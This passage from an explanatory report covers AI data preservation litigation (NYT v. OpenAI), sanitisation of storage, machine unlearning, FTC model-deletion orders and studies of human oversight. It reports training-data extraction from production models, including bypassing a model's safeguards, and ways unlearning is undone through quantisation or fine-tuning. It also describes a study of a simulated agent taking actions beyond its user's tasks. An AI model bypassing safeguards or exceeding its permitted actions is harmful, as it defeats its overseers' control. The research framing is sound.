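The last step, recording the reason, can matter years later. In 2022, OpenAI deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, a year before authors began to sue it. ArcaMax reports that the datasets are believed to have contained more than 100,000 books. OpenAI at first attributed the deletion to "non-use", but later withdrew that explanation and argued that its reasons were confidential communications with its lawyers. In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pre-trial disputes in the case, ruled that OpenAI had given up that confidentiality, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025). OpenAI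 (2025) objected to the ruling. A reason written down in 2022 might not have helped OpenAI's case, but it would have left less room for dispute about why the data was deleted.

### What can run automatically

The agency will have about 2,600 expired logs to delete each month, too many for a person to approve one by one. Software can delete records without individual approval if they fall under an approved schedule, no hold covers them, and nobody has an open complaint about them. It can also erase temporary files and duplicates, and carry out deletions that users request from their own accounts, since the login has confirmed who they are. Two people should still have to approve the deletion of weights, test sets or the only copy of a piece of evidence.

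An auditor can then check a sample before the recovery period ends. Suppose the auditor reads 60 of the 2,600 logs. If 5% of the deletions were wrong, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of finding none of the mistakes. If only 0.5% were wrong, that chance would be about 74%. Sampling can therefore reveal a badly written rule but will often miss rare errors, so the software should compare every record with the list of holds. The auditor should also look for expired records that the software failed to delete.

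A legal hold works only if staff can pause the software that deletes records. They need to be able to pause it for a narrow group of records, because stopping all deletion would override the deletion choices of people who have nothing to do with the case, a problem OpenAI faced in 2025.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

An organisation that faces a lawsuit in US federal court, or can reasonably expect one, must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. This generally means suspending routine deletion of that evidence.

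On 27 December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. It argued that OpenAI had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them for users. Other news organisations brought similar cases. ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' prompts and the answers, could show how often it reproduced news articles. But OpenAI kept erasing deleted chats, "temporary" chats and API logs after about 30 days. It says it told the newspaper's lawyers this in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months.

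In January 2025, the news organisations asked Wang to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. When the news organisations renewed their request in May, she noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without a court order.

#### The May 2025 order

In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

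According to OpenAI, the order affected people using ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored. If an affected user deleted a chat about an illness, they could no longer see it, but OpenAI kept a copy.

The next day, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. OpenAI (2025) argued that the order required it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. It also argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, from which the news organisations could take a representative sample.

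Wang refused in a second *Order* (2025) on 16 May. She described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many people did this, the remaining chats would not be representative. For example, if users deleted a tenth of all chats, and 1 in 1,000 of those reproduced an article, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the rest, the true rate would be 1.9 in 10,000. A sample of the remaining chats would show about half that.

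#### OpenAI's objections

On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that nobody had produced evidence that users were deleting chats to hide what they had done, and that the news organisations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. The remaining 0.006% could still matter, since out of a billion chats it would be 60,000.

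The order also covered API logs, where OpenAI had a better argument against it. Business customers could not delete individual logs, because OpenAI erased them all on the same timetable, so Wang's concern about selective deletion did not apply to these customers.

The company also cited the cost and the loss of users' trust. It had its own reasons to oppose the order, since the logs might contain evidence against the company, but it was the only party in the case arguing for users' privacy. The court rejected, on procedural grounds, a request to intervene from someone who objected that the order intruded on people outside the lawsuit.

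Wang told a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. She backed an OpenAI proposal to compare samples of deleted and retained logs, but kept the order in place meanwhile. On 26 June, Stein rejected OpenAI's objection. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

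#### How the order ended

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the duty as of 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests users made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the news organisations had listed, wherever the users were.

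As a result, if a user in Texas and a user in Paris had both deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI generally had to keep the Texas user's chat but could now erase the Paris user's. The document gives no reason for the exception, but European privacy law is a likely one. The GDPR allows companies to keep data to meet legal duties, but only duties under EU or member state law, so OpenAI could not have relied on that provision for a US court order. It might have used the GDPR's separate provision for legal claims.

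That month, OpenAI said that it was storing the remaining data separately, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it would not hand the data to anyone "at this time".

Before anyone sues, an organisation can prepare for such a demand by building tools that isolate a narrow set of records. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) similarly describes an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate ways to share evidence while protecting privacy. If OpenAI could have offered Wang a workable way to set aside relevant chats in January, she might have had less reason to order it to preserve almost everyone's chats in May.

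#### The dispute over 20 million chats

Meanwhile, the two sides disagreed over which retained chats OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from all 20 million, but proposed to search them itself and produce only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

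OpenAI had already delivered the sample in December, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Removing identities is often a sensible compromise between keeping records and deleting them, but if a tool removes too much, the record can no longer be used as evidence.

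In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off a decision on penalties. She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified about its data, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

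#### The request for penalties

On 9 July 2026, the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to penalise the company (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that since the lawsuit began, OpenAI has destroyed billions of logs and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also allege that it hid its ability to search for their articles. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The news organisations say that testimony in April 2026 contradicted this, but much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of their filing.

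Their most serious claim is that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the May 2025 order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the 20 million sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

The filing goes too far when it claims that OpenAI "took no steps" to obey. The October 2025 agreement, which the news organisations joined, refers to data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order, though those tables may have been incomplete. The dates of the missing chats also matter, because users' deletions took effect again after 26 September and OpenAI did not deliver the sample until December. OpenAI still had a general duty to preserve relevant evidence during that period, and its software should have skipped any chat already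 chosen for the sample.

The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that the logs contained substantial copying of their work, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. They also want the jury told of these findings. US federal rules allow the harshest penalties for losing electronic evidence that should have been preserved only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. The news organisations argue that OpenAI had this intent, and also rely on separate rules about disobeying court orders.

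In August, OpenAI accused the news outlets seeking sanctions against it of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, as MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the conduct at issue as routine in a heavily contested case. OpenAI also accuses The New York Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's list of developments in the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, runs to 30 October 2026 and includes no ruling on the sanctions motion.

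## Carrying out deletion and proving it

The benefits agency has decided to erase one claimant's training copy, and in 2033 it will erase the model as well. Staff have to make the data unrecoverable on every drive, backup and supplier's server that holds it, and keep evidence that they did. They have to deal with the model's weights separately.

### Clear, purge and destroy

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes only the entry that points to it. The contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The level matters because an intelligence agency has more tools for recovering data than someone who buys a second-hand server.

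The guide, SP 800-88 Revision 2, replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025. It focuses on how an organisation should run a sanitisation programme and leaves most technical instructions to other standards, such as IEEE 2883. The details below come from Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the draft NIST published that July.

| Method | What staff do | Who might still recover the data | Can anyone reuse the equipment? |
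|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite all the storage a user can reach, or reset the device to its factory state | Someone with specialist skills and tools | Yes |
| Purge | Use the drive's built-in erase commands, destroy its encryption keys, or demagnetise it | Nobody, even with the best laboratory methods | Usually, but rarely after demagnetising |
| Destroy | Burn, melt or disintegrate the drive | Nobody, even with the best laboratory methods | No |

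Clearing can miss data because many drives have more storage than a user can reach. In one of the draft's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes, but the user can reach only 900. The drive may move data between the two areas, so claimants' records could survive in the other 124 gigabytes even if the agency overwrote all 900. Purge commands can reach the hidden area, but the agency has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly.

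The method also has to suit the drive. Demagnetising works on some magnetic disks but not on flash memory, which most modern servers use. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against overwriting a disk as many as 39 times, as some older procedures required, because the extra passes add very little protection. They also advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, since even a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot of data.

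The agency's drives hold details of people's debts and illnesses, so clearing them would be a poor choice. The agency could purge the drives it wants to reuse and destroy any that no longer respond to commands.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Many drives encrypt everything they store. Destroying the encryption key makes the data unreadable, often in a fraction of a second. This method, called cryptographic erase, may be the only way for customers to purge cloud storage, because they cannot reach the physical drives.

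Cryptographic erase works only if the data were encrypted before they reached the drive and staff destroy every copy of the key. If the IT department keeps a recovery key in a safe, somebody could still read the data. The encrypted data also stay on the drive, so they are protected only as long as nobody can break the encryption.

An organisation can plan its encryption around its retention schedule. Suppose the benefits agency keeps six years of decision logs and encrypts each month's logs with a different key. It then needs 72 keys, and each month it destroys the oldest. Destroying a key makes every backup of the logs it encrypted unreadable at once, unless the backups also contain the key. When the charity sues over delays in 2026, the chief legal officer can preserve the 12 keys for that year and let the others be destroyed on schedule.

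Monthly keys would not let the agency erase one person's log alone, because destroying a key would erase everyone's logs for that month. The agency would need a separate key for each claim, which means 187,200 keys over six years. Software can manage that many, but losing a key by mistake would destroy a record that someone may need.

### Backups and suppliers

Without separate keys, staff often cannot remove one record from an old backup and must wait for the whole backup to expire. Suppose the agency keeps backups for 90 days and erases the claimant's training copy on 1 November 2027. Her data will remain in the backups until late January 2028. The agency should give her that date instead of telling her that everything has gone. It should also keep a list of erased claim numbers, so that if a server fails in December and staff restore a backup containing her file, they can erase the file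 again.

Suppliers may hold further copies, so the agency needs a list of every company that received the data, including subcontractors, and a written reply from each stating what it erased, how and when. If a cloud company stores several customers' data on the same drive, it cannot wipe the whole drive when one of them leaves. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept partial sanitisation in such cases but prefer sanitising the whole device when possible, because data can spill into areas that a partial erase does not reach.

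### What a certificate of sanitisation proves

After sanitising a device, staff complete a certificate. It records the device's make, model and serial number, the method and tool they used, who checked the result and how, and where the device will go next. The person responsible signs and dates it.

The check consists of verification, which establishes whether the technique finished without errors, and validation, which establishes whether it was good enough for that device and those data. If a technician puts a flash drive through a demagnetiser, the machine may work perfectly and still leave every file on the drive. The technician could truthfully report that the process was complete, but a competent validator should reject the result.

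A valid certificate covers only the device it names. Suppose the agency bought 12 drives for the benefits model, and in 2026 a technician removed a faulty one and left it in a drawer. Certificates for the 11 drives in the server would be correct, but one drive full of applications would still exist. A reviewer could find the missing drive only by comparing the certificates with purchase and repair records. A certificate for the server also doesn't show that nobody copied the data elsewhere, or that anyone changed a model trained on it.

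### Why data can survive in a model

During training, software adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs better fit the examples in the dataset. Each example affects many weights, which also reflect many other examples, so staff cannot find one person's record in the weights and erase it. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not change the weights.

For most records the remaining influence is a tiny change in a general pattern, but models can also memorise examples. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one document in the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) later extracted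 more than 10,000 memorised examples from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

The problem persists in more capable models. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the first *Harry Potter* book from four commercial models. They extracted 95.8% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to. They extracted only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. These differences may reflect refusals and filters as much as what each model had memorised.

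A famous book is much easier for a model to memorise than one benefit application, because training data contains many copies and quotations of the book. The agency's model also outputs a score, not text, so nobody can ask it to recite an application. An attacker could still use a membership inference attack to try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the attack succeeded, it would reveal that the person had once applied for emergency benefits.

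### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer might argue that it can keep a model after erasing the data used to train it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, considered that argument in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data.

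The Board answered that it does not. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain those data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

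To decide whether a model is anonymous, authorities must consider every means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of it, given the cost, time and technology available. A filter that blocks personal data in a chatbot's answers may make it less likely that users will obtain the data through queries, but it does not make extraction less likely if someone gets hold of the weights. Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one that a developer fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

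The EDPB also accepts that an authority may require less testing for an internal model than for one that anybody can download. The benefits agency keeps a sealed copy of its retired model that few people can reach, which makes an attack unlikely. But the agency also has to consider theft and accidental disclosure, so it would be wise to keep treating the weights as personal data, as its retention schedule does, unless it has evidence that they are anonymous.

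Evidence that a model is anonymous should include how the developer selected and reduced the training data, what it did to limit memorisation, how the number of parameters compares with the amount of training data, and who tested the model, when and how. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the documents do not support the claim of anonymity, an authority can find that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

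If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would be enough. A company that uses another developer's model must also make an appropriate check, such as finding out whether a court or authority has already ruled against the developer. But if the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect its later use.

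The Opinion does not settle what an organisation must do to a lawfully trained model when someone makes a valid erasure request. The answer probably depends on whether the person's data can be obtained from the model, which exceptions apply, and what removing the data would involve.

### Removing data from a model

Deleting the model is the most certain method, provided staff also delete its backups, the checkpoints saved during training, and any fine-tuned versions. But this ends the service and destroys the evidence, which will often be disproportionate when the aim is to remove one record.

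A developer can instead retrain the model from scratch without the record, which leaves nothing to remove from the new model. The developer has to keep the rest of the training data, delete the old weights, and test the new model for negative flips. Retraining a small benefits model might take an afternoon, while retraining a large language model can take months and cost many millions of dollars.

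#### Retraining in parts

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a way to retrain with less computation. The developer divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. For each new case, the system combines the models' answers by voting or averaging. Since each record is in only one part, the developer can remove it by retraining one model.

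Suppose the benefits agency has a million past applications and divides them into 20 parts of 50,000. Removing one application means retraining on at most 50,000 records, or 5% of the total. But if 40 people ask for erasure and their records are scattered at random, most parts will contain at least one of them:

expected parts to retrain = 20 × (1 − (19/20)⁴⁰) ≈ 17.4

| Random deletions, handled together | Parts to retrain, on average | Share of a full retraining |
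|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 40 | 17.4 | 87% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

The agency should still handle the 40 requests together. If it retrained after each one, it would process two million records (40 × 50,000), twice as many as if it retrained everything once. Since it normally has a month to respond, it could collect requests and retrain monthly.

SISA also divides each part into slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. If the deleted record is in the last slice, the developer has to repeat only the final stage of training. The agency could reduce the work further by grouping the records of people who seem likely to request erasure in one part. But those people may differ from other claimants, and the model trained on that part would then learn from an unusual group.

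Each of the 20 models is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, so rare kinds of claim may appear too seldom for any of them to learn. This is a serious drawback for large language models, which depend on enormous datasets. The developer must adopt SISA before training begins. Because the agency trained one model on all the data, SISA cannot help the claimant who wrote to the agency in October 2027.

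#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes a model's existing weights so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. For example, a developer can train a language model to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the weights may still contain the information.

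*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily unlearned content can return. Quantisation means storing a model's weights with less precision so that it needs less memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the content they were supposed to forget. After quantisation to four bits, the figure rose to 83%. The likely reason is that unlearning had moved the weights only slightly, and rounding moved many of them back. Many people quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so someone could restore the content without trying to.

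Further training can have the same effect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge, and could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is very little training. The figure may not carry over to removing one person's data, which is a different task from removing knowledge of a subject, but a developer should not assume that personal data would be harder to restore.

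Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a more promising result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. After unlearning, they copied the model, added random noise to the copy's weights, and trained it to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. In tests on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the data. It used 60–80% as much computing power as that retraining, so it lost most of the computation saved by not retraining.

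#### Testing whether the data have gone

Testers usually ask the model about the deleted content and see whether it answers, but this test is weak because a model that has only learned to refuse would pass. A stronger test compares the unlearned model with one trained from the start without the data. The tester rephrases the questions, quantises both models, and fine-tunes both on a small amount of related text. If the deleted content returns faster in the unlearned model, traces of it had remained.

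Training the comparison model is often impractical for developers, since they used unlearning to avoid retraining. They could run a membership inference test instead, but its result is hard to interpret. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can tell how often such a test would give a false alarm without knowing how the model would have behaved had it not seen the data. A negative result does not prove that the data was removed either, because a better attack might still detect it.

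Planted data can avoid this problem. Before training, a developer generates 20 groups of 100 random codes and adds one code from each group to the training data. It later removes those 20 codes with the same method it uses for real records, then measures the probability the model assigns to every code in each group. If no trace remains, about two of the 20 planted codes should rank in the top tenth of their group by chance. If 12 do, the method has failed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because real records may be harder to remove than random codes.

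### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses. It also kept photos from people who had deactivated their accounts. The main requirement of its 2021 settlement, quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, was to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

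The words "in part" make this very broad. Everalbum would have had to delete the model even if only one photo in a hundred had come from those users. The FTC's order uses the term "Affected Work Product" for what had to be deleted. Everalbum itself had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, and its reporting and compliance duties last 20 years. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement to delete models an "important course correction" from earlier settlements.

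In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal reports that it had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties that had received them. An organisation should also ask third parties to confirm the deletion, because an instruction does not show that they carried it out.

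In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai without telling the users. OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, settled with the FTC in March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data.

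The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the settlement restricted OkCupid and Match. Clarifai's statement about its models was therefore not made under an order like the one that bound Everalbum. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* reports that the settling companies must file a compliance report after a year, under penalty of perjury. According to The Next Web, Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether versions survive through licences or in models derived from them.

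In both the Everalbum and Clarifai cases, the company that had used the data also vouched for the deletion. A sworn statement gives the company's managers a strong reason to be truthful, but they may still overlook a copy. An outside examiner with access to storage records and training logs would have a better chance of finding it.

### Before signing that deletion is complete

Someone who did not carry out the deletion should review it. They should start with an inventory that staff made before erasing anything, because one made afterwards may include only what staff remembered to delete.

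| What was to be erased | Evidence to demand | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Files and drives | A certificate for every device, matched to purchase and repair records | A missing drive, or a method that does not suit it |
| Encrypted data | A log showing that staff destroyed the key, and a list of everywhere they had copied it | A surviving recovery key, or data stored before encryption began |
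| Backups | The date the last copy expires, and a test restore after that date | The record reappears |
| Suppliers' copies | A dated reply from each recipient, covering its subcontractors | Only the agency's own instruction is on file |
| A deleted model | Proof of erasure for weights, checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and backups | Training logs show another model that used the data |
| A retrained model | The list of records used in training, and a hash that matches the model in use | The record is on the list, or the old model is still running |
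| A model after approximate unlearning | Tests after quantisation and further training, against a model that never saw the data if possible | The only evidence is that the model refuses to answer |

A reviewer whose only evidence is that tests failed to recover the data should not describe the data as deleted. The reviewer could accurately write, "We reduced the model's ability to reproduce the data, and these tests did not recover them." If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them, so the reviewer can sign off on deletion only for the copies that the organisation controls.

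The agency could sign this statement for the claimant who wrote in October 2027: "We erased the training copy of your 2023 application on 1 November. Copies in our backups will expire by 31 January 2028. We have not removed your application's influence from the retired model, which we are keeping offline until June 2033 in case someone disputes a decision."

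## Whether human reviewers catch bad decisions

A second person's approval makes an update or a deletion safer only if that person notices faults and can act on them. Many oversight rules assume that reviewers will do both. Researchers have often tested this assumption, but mostly on people judging single cases, such as one loan or one mammogram. There is much less evidence about people who approve updates, retirements and deletions.

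### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials be able to depart from its advice, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies have two flaws.

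People are bad at overseeing algorithms. They accept wrong advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Green thinks the task is close to impossible, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes.

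The second flaw is that a human check can make a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

The benefits agency could have made the same mistake with its model, which found only 71% of urgent claims. If the agency had kept the model and asked a caseworker to sign each result, its files would have shown human approval for every claim, while the urgent claims the model missed still went into the three-week queue.

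Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that any human checks work, and to get public approval before using it. He does not want to remove people from these decisions. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment of a specific decision, so his criticism is not aimed at a committee that reviews an update. His own proposal resembles that kind of review.

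### Replies to Green

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats the criticism as serious but describes the research as mixed, and tries to define the conditions under which oversight works. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. It cites British child welfare experts who corrected faulty algorithmic advice, but also an experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

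Green also allows that human oversight could improve. He says how well it can work at best is an open empirical question, and notes that in some studies people do better when they record their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports the more hopeful view that human reviewers can catch bad decisions. It tested a tool that helps people review requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers check each legal requirement separately. With the tool, they were more accurate and 24–34% faster than those without it. In the category of cases with major defects, correct rejections and correct acceptances both rose by nine percentage points.

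Green and his critics agree that an organisation that relies on human review should have evidence that its own reviewers, with the information they are given, catch faults.

### Experiments on people who check AI advice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether participants had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Participants who had to supply the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses had no consistent effect.

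The strongest predictor of accuracy was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier, and sceptics caught more errors. The researchers did not assign those attitudes at random, so the study cannot show that making reviewers more sceptical would help. The finding on effort is easier to apply. A hospital that lets a reviewer approve an update with one click but demands a memo for a refusal should expect fewer refusals. Asking for written reasons for both decisions would remove the difference in effort.

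Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The product did not exist, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice, but they suggest that a run of good updates could leave a committee poorly prepared for a bad one.

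*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work.

People also ignore advice they should take. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

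Both problems can appear together. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

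The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and they followed neither very closely. Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. This limited influence still did harm, because participants on average favoured women without AI but discriminated against women with the biased model. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and calls for checks across the whole system.

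### What carries over to updates and deletions

These experiments all studied decisions on individual cases, and none tested whether a committee catches a faulty model update, a premature shutdown or a wrongful deletion.

A committee has some advantages over the people in the experiments. It can take days over a decision, and its members can question one another. It can also count an update's errors on cases with known answers, so its members do not need to be better at diagnosis than the model. This answers much of Green's point about an impossible task, at least where such cases exist. But the committee usually sees only the evidence that developers choose to present, and it makes so few decisions that its members may never learn which ones were wrong.

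The closest experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, involved approving an AI agent's actions, including a permanent deletion. Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a "day" of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them.

| How people gave permission | Participants | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Approved deleting an old timesheet, when asked |
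|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 34 | 60% | 12 of 34 |
| A model screened actions and passed doubtful ones to the person | 44 | 54% | 16 of 44 |
| Set standing rules first ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 35 | 40% | 17 of 29 |

People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. That figure includes a fairly harmless phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding that call, they approved about a third.

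The standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions that came back to them. An organisation that approves changes in advance could make the same mistake if its plan refers every difficult question to a busy manager.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the review works. The study is limited because nothing real was at stake and Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment.

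Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. They ran three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. The last tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with the display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than without it (0.85). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates. Even so, designers of one-page summaries for approvers should check that the summaries improve decisions as well as making them feel easier.

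### How approval becomes a formality

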